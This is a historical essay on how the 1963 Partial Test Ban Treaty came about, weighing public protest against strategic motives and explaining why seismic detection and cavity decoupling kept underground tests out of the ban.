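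In February 1955 Strauss brought the National Security Council a shortened public announcement on fallout that left out its genetic effects. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Dulles thought the short version would be more reassuring and would give "the right slant" to the longer one.

In June 1957 Teller and two colleagues from the weapons laboratories told Eisenhower at the White House that if testing continued, the United States could eventually build "clean" bombs that produced no fallout. The uranium around the fusion fuel was a large source of fission debris, and designers could replace it with a metal such as lead. On this view, a test ban would leave the world with the dirty bombs it already had, so people who feared fallout should support more tests.

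Eisenhower took the idea seriously, but he warned his visitors that the government faced "an extremely difficult world opinion situation". The idea also had technical problems. Because a hydrogen bomb needs fission to start it, some debris was unavoidable. The unusually clean 50-megaton Soviet bomb of 1961 still released as much fission energy as about 70 Trinity explosions. Even pure fusion would release neutrons that turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon, as the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov pointed out in 1958. The uranium also supplied much of a bomb's power, as it had in Bravo, so armed forces had good reason to keep it.

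The AEC had worked on such designs in its 17-shot Pacific series of 1956. In August 1958 John McCone, Strauss's successor as chairman, told colleagues, "Our clean bombs are large; they are not field weapons," according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. McCone saw this as a reason to go on testing, but by then the secretary of state had decided that further testing would do the country too much harm.

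### How the moratorium began

The start of the moratorium in 1958 is the best evidence that protest influenced policy. In March the CIA learned that the Soviet government was about to announce a halt to its own tests. Dulles called senior officials together and proposed that the United States announce a halt first, to take effect after that year's test series. He told them he desperately needed a gesture to impress world opinion. Strauss and the Pentagon fought the plan, and Eisenhower would not overrule them. Eisenhower remarked that testing was not evil, but that people had come to believe it was.

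The Soviet announcement came on 31 March, just after the Soviet Union had finished a test series. On 26 April Dulles consulted a panel of outside advisers that included two retired generals. Four days later the State Department (1958) told the White House in a memorandum that the "slight military gains" from further testing seemed smaller than the political losses, which could leave the United States in "moral isolation". Dulles gave other reasons too. As long as the United States insisted on testing, the Soviet Union could avoid answering American proposals to stop making bombs and allow aerial inspection. James Killian, the president's science adviser, had also argued persuasively that more tests would help the Soviet programme more than the American one.

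McCone tried to save part of the testing programme by suggesting either unlimited underground tests or above-ground tests with a yearly limit of one megaton of fission yield for each side. In early August, at the same meeting where McCone spoke about clean bombs, Dulles replied that he had liked such ideas at first and would be sorry to see testing stop. But he said that Japan, India and the governments likely to come to power in Britain and West Germany would not support the United States, and that few countries would want American bases on their soil. He considered this isolation a greater danger than a massive atomic attack, provided the United States kept its ability to retaliate.

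Dulles was speaking in secret to officials who mostly wanted more tests, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his respect for public opinion. Eisenhower also told Teller and others on 12 August that the new bombs were tremendously powerful, but less powerful than world opinion in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. On 22 August, a day after Western and Soviet experts in Geneva had reported on ways to monitor a ban, he offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The halt and negotiations on a ban were to begin on 31 October. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union carried out two more in the first days of November.

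The timing has other explanations. In March a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had concluded that by the end of 1958 the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon, so a halt would come at a convenient moment. Britain had by then tested its hydrogen bomb, and the US Congress had just allowed closer nuclear cooperation with it. Killian told the August meeting that the problem was now the expectations raised by the Geneva talks rather than the radiation hazard. Eisenhower also had his own reasons. According to Burr and Montford, he complained to Strauss that the AEC's policy offered only an endless arms race. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, trace this divided attitude to 1945. The United States felt it could not do without nuclear weapons but disliked depending on them and kept looking for ways to control them.

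These considerations made a halt easier to accept, but they do not show that it would have happened without the protests. The AEC and the Pentagon knew about the American lead and still wanted to test. They lost the argument because Dulles and Eisenhower judged that more tests would alienate friendly countries. Protest therefore worked largely through diplomacy. Voters and marchers in allied countries alarmed their governments, or seemed likely to elect new ones, so American officials had to consider their alliances and bases. This strategic concern would hardly have arisen if so many people had not objected to the tests.

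### How the moratorium ended

The halt lasted almost three years, much longer than Eisenhower had first offered. Its opponents feared it would become permanent. In the *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1958), dated 10 December, Strauss noted that Teller was convinced the Geneva talks would end in an agreement seriously harmful to the United States. Instead, the negotiators remained unable to agree on inspection. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ruined a summit that might have produced a deal. Military leaders on both sides were pressing to resume testing.

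Khrushchev was the first to resume testing, on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. That same day, leaders of the non-aligned countries, including Nehru, were opening a conference in Belgrade. No audience was more likely to make the Soviet government hesitate. On 27 October the United Nations General Assembly voted 87 to 11 to appeal to the Soviet Union not to explode its planned 50-megaton bomb. The Soviet Union exploded it three days later.

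Opposition inside the Soviet Union had no more effect. Wittner counts the appeals of Soviet scientists among the pressures against testing, and some of those scientists were indispensable to the weapons programme. But Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, failed in 1958 to persuade Khrushchev to stop testing. When Sakharov argued against resuming tests in the summer of 1961, Khrushchev publicly rebuked him for meddling in politics.

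The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, but Kennedy waited until April 1962 to resume them in the atmosphere. In 1956 Stevenson had claimed that the country could resume testing within eight weeks of a Soviet violation, and *Time* had replied that a major test took about two years to prepare. Both estimates were wrong for atmospheric tests, which took almost eight months to resume. The delay suggests that Kennedy felt some pressure over fallout, since he first resumed the kind of test that was meant to produce none.

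Wittner calls the resumption of testing one of the "last gasps of the nuclear hawks" before the treaty, which considerably understates it. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, while they and Britain had carried out 231 atmospheric tests in the six years from 1953 to 1958. Public opinion had made testing more politically damaging, but Khrushchev accepted that damage in 1961, and Kennedy's advisers could then argue that American restraint was giving the Soviet Union an advantage.

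### Women Strike for Peace and Norman Cousins

The new tests brought new people into the movement. On 1 November 1961, two days after the 50-megaton explosion, about 50,000 women demonstrated in 60 American cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*. Dagmar Wilson, a children's book illustrator, had started the group behind the protests, Women Strike for Peace, weeks earlier. Many of its members were mothers worried about radioactive milk. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later credited the group, SANE and Pauling, more than government arms control officials, with persuading the president to support the treaty. The Nobel committee announced Pauling's peace prize on 10 October 1963, the day the treaty took effect, according to EBSCO.

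Wiesner's testimony carries weight because he worked beside Kennedy and gave less credit to insiders like himself. Cousins's part is harder to judge. In November 1962 he offered to visit Khrushchev on Kennedy's behalf, and over the following months he carried messages between the two leaders. He also helped write Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University in June 1963, which Khrushchev praised warmly. Wittner, in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, considers his role critical. Cousins was a founder of SANE, but on these trips he was an unofficial envoy for a president who already wanted a treaty. His success is evidence that a campaigner could be a useful go-between, which is a weaker claim than that the campaign forced Kennedy to act.

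The timing of the agreement is a more serious problem for Wittner's view. In April 1959 the United States, with British support, first proposed a ban that would leave out underground tests, and it made similar offers in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev refused to consider such a treaty until the late spring of 1963. Western protest may well explain why Western governments kept offering to end the tests that caused most of the fallout, but it does not explain why Khrushchev rejected these offers for four years and then accepted.

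## The view that governments signed for strategic reasons

Historians who explain the treaty by state interest start from the fact that protest had been strong since 1957, while Khrushchev's position shifted within a few months in 1963. In November 1961 the Soviet Union had proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, together with an open-ended moratorium on underground tests. In July 1963 Khrushchev dropped the demand for a moratorium. On this view, he and Kennedy acted because of China, West Germany and the state of their own weapons programmes.

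Marc Trachtenberg, a diplomatic historian, sets out the broadest version of this view. His 1999 book, reviewed in Kirkus Reviews' *A Constructed Peace*, treats Germany's place in Europe as the central question of the Cold War up to 1963. His later chapter, *The structure of great power politics, 1963–1975* (2010), describes Kennedy's most basic goal as an understanding with the Soviet Union in which each respected the other's most basic interests. In *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, Mastny (2008) also places the treaty within superpower relations, asking in his subtitle whether it was "a missed opportunity for Détente", or easing of tension.

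### China

Kennedy wanted a test ban partly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. On 21 March 1963 he told a news conference that in the 1970s the United States might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had them, and he called this the greatest possible danger. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given a lower estimate a month earlier. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) reports that McNamara's paper of February 1963 estimated that eight countries would gain the capability over the next decade. An earlier version had put the number at 16, only a few of which would build weapons, but included a warning that the spread of reactors might add many more in the 1970s.

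In private Kennedy was more specific, telling the National Security Council on 22 January that the main purpose of the treaty talks was to "halt or delay" a Chinese bomb. W. Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, wrote to him the next day that cooperation with Moscow might "compel China to stop nuclear development". Harriman thought fear of a nuclear-armed Germany would help persuade the Russians to cooperate. Burr and Richelson (2001) published this letter in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, along with an April study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff on how to make China accept a test ban. The options in the study ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons plants. The Chiefs preferred joint action with the Soviet Union but saw no guarantee that any method would work. In May Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the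 matter over lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who refused to discuss it.

The treaty could hurt China even if China did not sign it. Once most countries had joined, a Chinese test would defy nearly all of them, and Kennedy's advisers hoped that Washington and Moscow might then agree on how to respond. Wang (2020) argues that the administration was more concerned with exploiting the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing than with deepening it, because it needed the Soviet Union to keep some influence over China. In October 1962, Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, had doubted that Moscow would have such influence.

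A partial ban was also poorly suited to this purpose. McNamara thought an atmospheric ban would do less than a comprehensive one to stop the spread of weapons, since newcomers could still test underground. Burr and Montford report that some of Kennedy's advisers shared this doubt but "believed it was worth a try". The China motive explains why Kennedy was keen for a treaty better than it explains why he accepted a partial one.

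### West Germany

In 1954 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, pledged not to develop nuclear weapons on West German soil. *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) describes this as a precondition for his country's rearmament and entry into NATO. Adenauer held that the pledge bound him only while circumstances stayed the same, and that it covered making the weapons but not stockpiling or using them. At a meeting in November 1961, President Kennedy told him that the pledge should hold "for the time being at least". Lahti, whose dissertation covers American policy on the spread of nuclear weapons, thinks Kennedy was probably being tactful.

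A more immediate worry for Soviet leaders was the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a nuclear-armed NATO fleet with crews from several countries. It would have given West Germany a limited say over nuclear weapons. Washington saw the fleet as a way to keep West Germany from wanting a bomb of its own. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the Soviet Union feared any step that would bring West Germany closer to one. In April 1963 it rejected an American draft agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons because it allowed the fleet.

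Trachtenberg traces even the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1962 largely to this fear. He argues that Khrushchev put pressure on West Berlin, where the Western position was weak, to keep nuclear weapons out of German hands. Lahti points out that other accounts differ. Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in Kennedy's White House, also stressed the flow of refugees out of East Germany, and Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, left the nuclear question out of his account of the crises. But at the time, Rusk's own department considered promising Moscow that West Germany would remain non-nuclear in return for secure access to West Berlin, so American officials thought the fear was real enough to use in negotiations.

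A test ban would be another obstacle to West Germany acquiring nuclear weapons. State Department officials had concluded in 1958 that the Russians probably saw a ban as a "relatively cheap way" to stop or slow new nuclear powers. But they were considering a ban on all tests, and the 1963 treaty left West Germany free to test underground. Khrushchev also signed without getting the Multilateral Force withdrawn, so he settled for very little if Germany was his overriding concern.

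### Cuba and the finished test series

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two powers came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, gave both leaders a reason to want some agreement. In letters on 28 October, the day the crisis eased, Khrushchev and Kennedy each acknowledged the need to cooperate on nuclear arms control. By the end of the year Khrushchev had accepted the principle of a few inspections on Soviet soil. Lahti writes that the crisis also made stopping the spread of nuclear weapons more important to Kennedy.

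The Cuban Missile Crisis alone cannot explain the treaty. Talks in New York in January 1963 failed over the number of inspections, and Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban for months. The crisis also revived the public's fear of nuclear war, so it is not evidence for the strategic view alone.

By then both countries had finished their large test series of 1961 and 1962, so they had less to give up by stopping. Each also had a lead it could hope to preserve. McNamara had advised Kennedy in July 1962 that the United States was ahead in small weapons with high yields, and that an atmospheric ban would let it keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The Joint Chiefs believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in tests of very large bombs. But the three nuclear powers had also finished test series in 1958, and then agreed only to a moratorium, which the Soviet Union broke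 within three years. Finishing a series made a pause convenient, but it doesn't fully explain why governments signed a treaty of unlimited duration.

### From American University to Moscow

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy gave the speech at American University that Norman Cousins had helped to write. He announced high-level talks in Moscow on a comprehensive ban and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, a top-secret account of how the Moscow mission came about, American officials expected another Soviet atmospheric series soon, while their own would not be ready until the summer of 1964. Kennedy was therefore giving up less than he appeared to, since he could not have tested in the atmosphere for about a year anyway, and he was making it more awkward for Khrushchev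 to do so.

Three days later officials met to plan the mission. Harriman, whom Kennedy had chosen to lead it, was not optimistic and called the test ban "merely a star on the stage of events". Others doubted that a partial ban would really limit the spread of weapons, which the memorandum calls its major objective. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, brought up the partial ban. He and Rusk had apparently told Dobrynin that such a treaty would help the Soviet Union catch up in small battlefield weapons. They may also have suggested that the United States would hold back its underground tests unless the Soviet Union overdid its own. The memorandum mentions conflicting records of whether Thompson made this offer.

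At another planning meeting, on 20 June, the British ambassador in Washington, David Ormsby-Gore, said that a test ban depended on the outcome of talks that Soviet and Chinese leaders were about to hold in Moscow. His statement is some of the best evidence for the strategic view because he made it before those talks began. The Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping attacked all areas of Soviet policy, and the quarrel worsened as the treaty neared completion. Signing could then do little further harm to Khrushchev's relations with Beijing. The test ban talks also contributed to the quarrel, because the Chinese saw them as aimed at China.

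Khrushchev made his public offer in East Berlin on 2 July. He accused the West of wanting inspections for espionage and proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where inspections were not needed. He coupled this with a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The Americans and British wanted to keep the test ban separate from the non-aggression pact, which raised the question of whether the West accepted the division of Germany. Time's *Cold War* reported that the West German government was upset about the Moscow talks for this reason.

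Harriman and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, had a long meeting with Khrushchev on 15 July. Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of a few inspections. Harriman and Hailsham recorded that their governments would still prefer a comprehensive ban, then settled the main question by agreeing to a partial one as a first step. Khrushchev also proposed a freeze on military budgets and limits on the forces stationed in the two Germanies, but the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting quotes Harriman's conclusion that Khrushchev was ready to go ahead with the test ban without the pact.

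That day Kennedy cabled Harriman to press the matter of China and find out whether Khrushchev would be willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" against its nuclear programme. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant a military strike or something less definite. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) takes a remark by William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, as a sign that senior officials had even considered working with Moscow to arrange an "accidental" bombing. Khrushchev gave Harriman no opening. He would not admit to being worried and said that China would be "more restrained" once it had the bomb.

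His denial is weak evidence, because a communist leader could hardly discuss an attack on another communist country with the Americans, however bad relations had become. In September, Hughes (1963), the State Department's intelligence chief, concluded in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* that the Soviet leadership clearly opposed a Chinese bomb. The wife of Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had been more open at a reception in July, when she told the American ambassador that the treaty would let Moscow call China to account when it first tested a bomb.

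By 18 July Harriman had a theory, and in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* he told Washington that Khrushchev's first concern was his struggle with China for leadership of the communist movement. If nearly every country joined the treaty, China would stand alone in refusing. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, had told Harriman that "all 130 countries" should join, so that the poorer ones, especially in Africa, would put great pressure on Beijing. Harriman thought this would give Moscow a trump card, though he called his theory "still too nebulous to accept".

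The remaining dispute was over withdrawal. The Americans wanted a clause that let a party leave if someone else's nuclear explosion threatened it, chiefly with China in mind. Gromyko refused to mention explosions, perhaps because this would have looked like an American demand that Moscow restrain the Chinese. The first Soviet draft let a party leave for any reason at three months' notice, and *Telegram From the Department of State* warned that the Senate would undoubtedly reject it. The two sides compromised on the phrase "extraordinary events", which appears in the final treaty. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed it 21 days after the talks opened.

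### France and China refuse

Moscow wanted France to join the treaty as much as Washington wanted China to join. Khrushchev's draft named France as an original party, and he gave this up only after Harriman agreed that it was important for France to join later. A French refusal would also make it harder to present China as the lone offender. To win French consent, Kennedy wrote to President Charles de Gaulle that the United States would explore alternatives that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, hinting at sharing weapon designs. De Gaulle declined because any such help would come with conditions on how France could use its weapons, which he considered incompatible with sovereignty.

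China publicly attacked the treaty on 31 July and called for a conference of all heads of government to prohibit nuclear weapons altogether. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), China's ambassador in Warsaw, Wang, repeated the case to an American diplomat a week later, saying that the treaty let the nuclear powers consolidate their monopoly and legalised American underground testing while restricting peace-loving countries. The complaint was self-interested but had some basis. The Spectator (1963) pointed out in October that newcomers could still get round the treaty in several ways, including underground tests and withdrawal, but judged that France and China were right to see it as a challenge to their nuclear ambitions.

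The treaty soon failed at Kennedy's stated purpose, when China exploded its first bomb, in the atmosphere, in October 1964. The strategic explanation could still be right, because it concerns what leaders hoped for in 1963, but the test shows that they were hoping for a lot from a weak treaty.

West Germany joined the treaty but was also unhappy with it. Adenauer complained to McNamara that Washington had not consulted him, and he feared that East Germany's signature would amount to Western recognition of its government. McNamara replied that the treaty would preserve an American lead in atomic technology that the Soviet Union could never close.

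### The Senate and the campaign for ratification

Kennedy began to worry about the Senate before Harriman left for Moscow. On 9 July he discussed the Joint Chiefs' doubts with McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, their chairman. *Newly Declassified 1963 Presidential Recording Presents Executive Exchange* (John F. Kennedy Library, 2007) describes the recording, in which Kennedy says that the Chiefs could testify as they liked once he had presented his case. He feared that word would leak during the negotiations that they had met and declared even an atmospheric ban a threat. In that case, he said, "we would be in a terrible shape".

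Kennedy made his case for the treaty on radio and television on 26 July, the day after the initialling, and called it a first step on a long journey. The White House then campaigned for it throughout August and September. Kennedy lobbied doubtful Republicans and presented the treaty as a matter for both parties. The Joint Chiefs approved it in return for conditions on future testing and monitoring, which removed the most dangerous opposition. Edward Teller and the Republican right still attacked the treaty, but the Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the two-thirds it needed.

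On the strategic view, the president's campaign for the treaty suggests that public opinion partly followed leaders, since a president forced into a treaty by the public would not have needed to work so hard to sell it. Burr and Montford credit the treaty's wide approval to both the White House and years of campaigning by opponents of nuclear weapons, and do not try to separate the two.

Gallup found about as much support for the treaty in August 1963, after Kennedy's address, as it had found for a mutual halt in April 1957, when the government was defending its tests. The comparison is rough because the earlier question covered all tests, but it makes it unlikely that the White House created a majority from nothing. Most Americans had long made their support conditional on a Soviet promise, which Kennedy's diplomacy secured. The White House campaign probably did more to reassure senators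 and keep opposition from growing than to create that majority.

### What protest still explains

A defender of the protest explanation can accept almost all of this history and still ask why the governments valued the treaty so much. In Harriman's theory, Khrushchev wanted to use the test ban to isolate China, but this could work only because people in Asia and Africa cared about testing. Harriman called it a "highly emotional subject" there, and a treaty on an obscure military matter would have put no pressure on Beijing. Nine years of alarm over fallout had made it embarrassing to refuse a test ban, and on Harriman's theory Khrushchev meant to use that embarrassment against China.

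Public opinion also came up repeatedly in the talks. Khrushchev said that a ban in three environments met the demands of world opinion. When the negotiators considered an article permitting peaceful explosions, he objected that world opinion would not understand it, and they dropped it. According to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman recommended the partial ban to Khrushchev as a way to overcome the world's fear of what atmospheric tests might do to future generations. Both men were speaking in private, where they had little to gain by flattering the public, though some of this language was surely for show.

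The form of the treaty also fits this reply. Governments concerned only with the spread of weapons would have wanted to ban underground tests too, as McNamara did. The deadlock over inspection ruled that out, and protest helps to explain why a partial ban still seemed worth signing, because it ended the tests that people feared most. But the strategic account better explains the date. Protest had made atmospheric testing politically difficult well before 1963, and only the break with China and the recent end of the test series distinguish that summer from the years in which Khrushchev had refused.

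### The records that would decide

American motives are fairly well documented in telegrams, minutes and tapes, but much of the evidence for Soviet motives is American guesswork. The CIA told the Joint Chiefs on 30 July that Moscow wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, damage China, and calm Europe so that the Soviet Union could cut defence spending. That list is plausible but unranked.

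The most useful records would be those of the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, between early March 1963, when Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection, and his speech on 2 July. They might show whether he raised China, Germany, military spending or foreign opinion in explaining the change to his colleagues. The Soviet weapons ministry's plans could show whether it had another atmospheric series ready, as the Americans believed. If it did and Khrushchev cancelled it, he gave up something of military value, and the argument that both sides had simply finished testing is much weaker. Soviet embassy reports from Africa and Asia could show whether Moscow had assessed opposition to testing there before deciding to use it against China.

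To test the claim that public opinion followed the president during the ratification campaign, researchers could compare answers to the same poll question from before Kennedy's address of 26 July and from September, and check the White House's counts of letters for and against the treaty. A sharp rise in approval of the treaty after the address would support the claim.

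## Why underground tests were left out of the treaty

On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain put two draft treaties before the disarmament conference in Geneva. One would have banned all tests and set up a fifteen-state commission, an international staff, a network of seismic stations and on-site inspections. The other was a partial ban and, as Jacobson and Stein point out, required no international controls. Eleven months later the negotiators in Moscow settled for a version of the second. The drafts differed largely because of the physics of detection. But governments also disagreed about how much certainty a ban needed, and some of their advisers did not want a comprehensive ban on any terms they were likely to get.

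### How monitors detect each kind of test

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is hard to hide. Aircraft can collect its debris on filters, and no natural event produces a cloud of fresh fission products. Distant instruments can also record its flash, its radio pulse and a pressure wave too low-pitched for people to hear. Sound from an underwater explosion can cross an ocean, and satellites can detect the X-rays from an explosion in space. The only sign of a well-contained underground test that distant monitors can normally detect is the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause.

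In principle, explosions and earthquakes shake the ground differently. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so it mainly produces compressional waves, which move rock back and forth along the line of travel and arrive before other seismic waves. An earthquake happens when blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong shear waves that move rock from side to side. Seismometers all around an explosion should therefore record a first movement away from the source, while those around an earthquake should record movement away from it in some directions and toward it in others. Depth also helps distinguish them, since an event many kilometres down cannot be a bomb.

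These differences are much harder to see in weak signals. Background noise can hide the first movement, and the few stations that record anything may all lie in directions where an earthquake would also push the ground outward. Small events are also harder to sort because there are so many small earthquakes. Seismologists measure an event's size by its magnitude, and each whole unit down the scale means waves a tenth as high and roughly ten times as many earthquakes. A network may detect thousands of small events without showing what caused them.

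Linking more seismometers in an array helps detect weaker signals, but sensitivity grows more slowly than the number of instruments. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that sensitivity improves by at most the square root of that number, so sixteen instruments can pick up signals about a quarter as strong as a single one can.

### Rainier and the Geneva experts

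Rainier, set off in a Nevada tunnel in September 1957, was the first contained nuclear test that seismologists could study. It also led to an early dispute about the testers' honesty. In March 1958 the AEC announced that no instrument more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away had recorded the explosion. The journalist I. F. Stone found that government seismologists had records from as far away as Alaska, about 2,300 miles (3,700 kilometres) away, and the AEC corrected its statement. The difference mattered politically because, if tests could be detected only within 250 miles, monitoring a ban would have required stations all over the Soviet Union.

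That summer Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts. They studied how to detect tests by sampling the air for debris, listening for sound waves, recording seismic waves and picking up electromagnetic signals. They agreed on a network of about 170 control posts. According to Burr and Montford, the network was expected to detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons.

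The experts could agree partly because they left the most political questions open. Their report was ambiguous about who would work at the posts and how the organisation running them would decide that an unexplained event called for an on-site inspection. Staffing mattered because Washington would trust a post on Soviet territory less if Soviet citizens ran it than if foreigners did, even if the seismometer were the same.

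### The new data

The experts had based their estimates for underground tests heavily on Rainier. In October 1958, just before the moratorium, the United States carried out several more underground tests in Nevada, including Blanca. From these, American seismologists concluded that explosions produced weaker signals than the experts had estimated. Many more earthquakes would therefore produce signals about as strong as those of a five-kiloton test, and more of them would need inspecting. The United States presented the new data to the Soviet delegation in January 1959, two months into the negotiations, and the Soviets objected to reopening a report that everyone had accepted.

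Burr and Montford call the American conclusion erroneous. The clearest correction came from Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear explosions. According to Jacobson and Stein, the usual American estimate had been that 60 to 100 events a year in the Soviet Union would reach magnitude 4.75 and remain unidentified. Vela's research reduced this to 10 to 15. The estimate for unidentified events of all magnitudes fell by about 60 percent, to between 50 and 75 a year.

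Seismic readings from Nevada tests were also a poor guide to Soviet explosions. Hot rock deep beneath the western United States absorbs seismic waves more strongly than the older, colder rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion in Kazakhstan registers as larger than an equal one in Nevada. Long after the treaty, this difference led Americans to suspect that the Soviet Union was exceeding an agreed yield limit. In 1988 each country let the other's monitors measure a test on site. Pifer (2024) writes in *The logic for US ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that the data settled the American doubts.

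In 1959 officials had data from only a few explosions, and the new measurements were real. None of this shows that they invented the problem. But the government treated a provisional result as a reason to distrust the whole Geneva system, and the estimate behind that distrust stood for about three years.

### Hiding a test in a cavity

Opponents of a ban soon had a second argument, that a tester might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, worked out this method, called decoupling, with his colleagues in 1959. An explosion in solid rock crushes the material around it and drives a strong shock wave into the ground. In a big enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out first and presses on the walls more gently. The walls flex without breaking, and much less energy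 leaves as seismic waves.

How much this helps can be estimated from a standard formula for hard rock, which Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine (1992) published in *Seismic yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River test site*, a study of tests in Kazakhstan:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

For a five-kiloton explosion in solid rock, the logarithm of 5 is about 0.70, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.52, or about 5.0. Decoupling by a factor of 70 makes the explosion look like one of 5 ÷ 70 = 0.071 kilotons, or 71 tons. The logarithm of 0.071 is about −1.15, so the magnitude is 4.45 − 0.86, or about 3.6.

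The factor of 70 is the best result on record, and testers achieved it in salt. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences that put the factor for other rock at only 20 to 40. A tunnel is easier to dig than a sphere but muffles less, by a factor of about 5 to 10 in the experiments with chemical explosives that Kitov cites. For the same five kilotons, the formula gives:

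| Where the bomb explodes | Reduction | Apparent yield | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid rock | none | 5 kilotons | 5.0 |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 times | 500 to 1,000 tons | 4.2 to 4.5 |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 125 to 250 tons | 3.8 to 4.0 |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 times | 71 tons | 3.6 |

The last three magnitudes are rough and may be too high. The formula comes from much larger explosions, and below a kiloton the waves probably weaken faster with decreasing yield than it predicts. Even so, the table shows why decoupling alarmed the negotiators. A drop from 5.0 to 3.6 reduces the height of the waves to about 1/24. By the ten-to-one rule for earthquakes, about 24 times as many natural events are then at least as strong as the test.

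Hiding a test this way would require a lot of digging. Kitov estimates that a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide a one-kiloton explosion. If the volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, five kilotons would need a radius of 34 metres, and the cheating country would have to remove nearly 170,000 cubic metres of rock or salt without anyone noticing the spoil. Radioactive gas may also reach the surface through cracks in hard rock. Thick salt seals better, but few test sites have it. The argument about decoupling affected the talks years before anyone knew how well the method worked. Nobody had decoupled a nuclear explosion when the argument began, and the United States did not try it until 1966, in a salt dome in Mississippi.

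### The threshold ban of 1960

One way around the problem was to ban only the tests that instruments could identify. In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty covering the atmosphere, the oceans, outer space as far as it could be monitored, and underground explosions above seismic magnitude 4.75. In March the Soviet Union accepted the idea of a threshold if the three powers also declared a moratorium on smaller underground tests. The West agreed to a moratorium in principle.

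Burr and Montford write that the leaders still had to settle the number of inspections in each country and the length of the moratorium. They were due to meet in Paris in May, but the U-2 incident on 1 May wrecked the summit, and the talks in Geneva went on without much hope.

The 1960 negotiations were probably the closest the three governments came to restricting underground tests before 1963, but the role of the U-2 incident in their failure is easily overstated. The hardest question was the number of inspections, which three more years of bargaining did not settle. The proposed moratorium would also have depended on trust, since it covered the explosions that nobody could reliably identify. After the Soviet Union broke the existing moratorium in 1961, the United States refused to accept another without a formal agreement.

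### From twenty inspections to seven

At first the sides disagreed about who would control the inspections. The Soviet Union wanted what amounted to a veto in the control commission, and control posts staffed mainly by the host country. It later dropped its demand for a veto, and the dispute shifted to the number of inspections.

In the early 1960s the United States usually proposed 20 inspections a year, based on checking a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. The Western draft treaty of 1961 led to a formal request for 12 to 20, depending on how many events occurred. The Soviet Union usually offered three, but in late 1961 it withdrew that offer and insisted that each country's own instruments were enough.

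As Vela reduced the estimate of unidentified events, the West also lowered the number of inspections it asked for. The British delegate said in 1962 that it would be "a double handful at most". That autumn the American ambassador, Arthur Dean, told his Soviet counterpart in New York that Washington might accept as few as eight to ten. At about the same time Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, met the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov in Washington. Jacobson and Stein report that Wiesner urged the Soviet Union to return to its offer of a small number and said he was confident that the United States could then lower its own, but he did not mean that the United States would accept three.

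According to Norman Cousins, Khrushchev said he had persuaded the Soviet Council of Ministers to offer three inspections again because he believed this would secure a treaty. The Americans welcomed the offer as a start and asked for more inspections. To Khrushchev this looked like a broken promise, and he had used some of his authority at home to get the offer approved.

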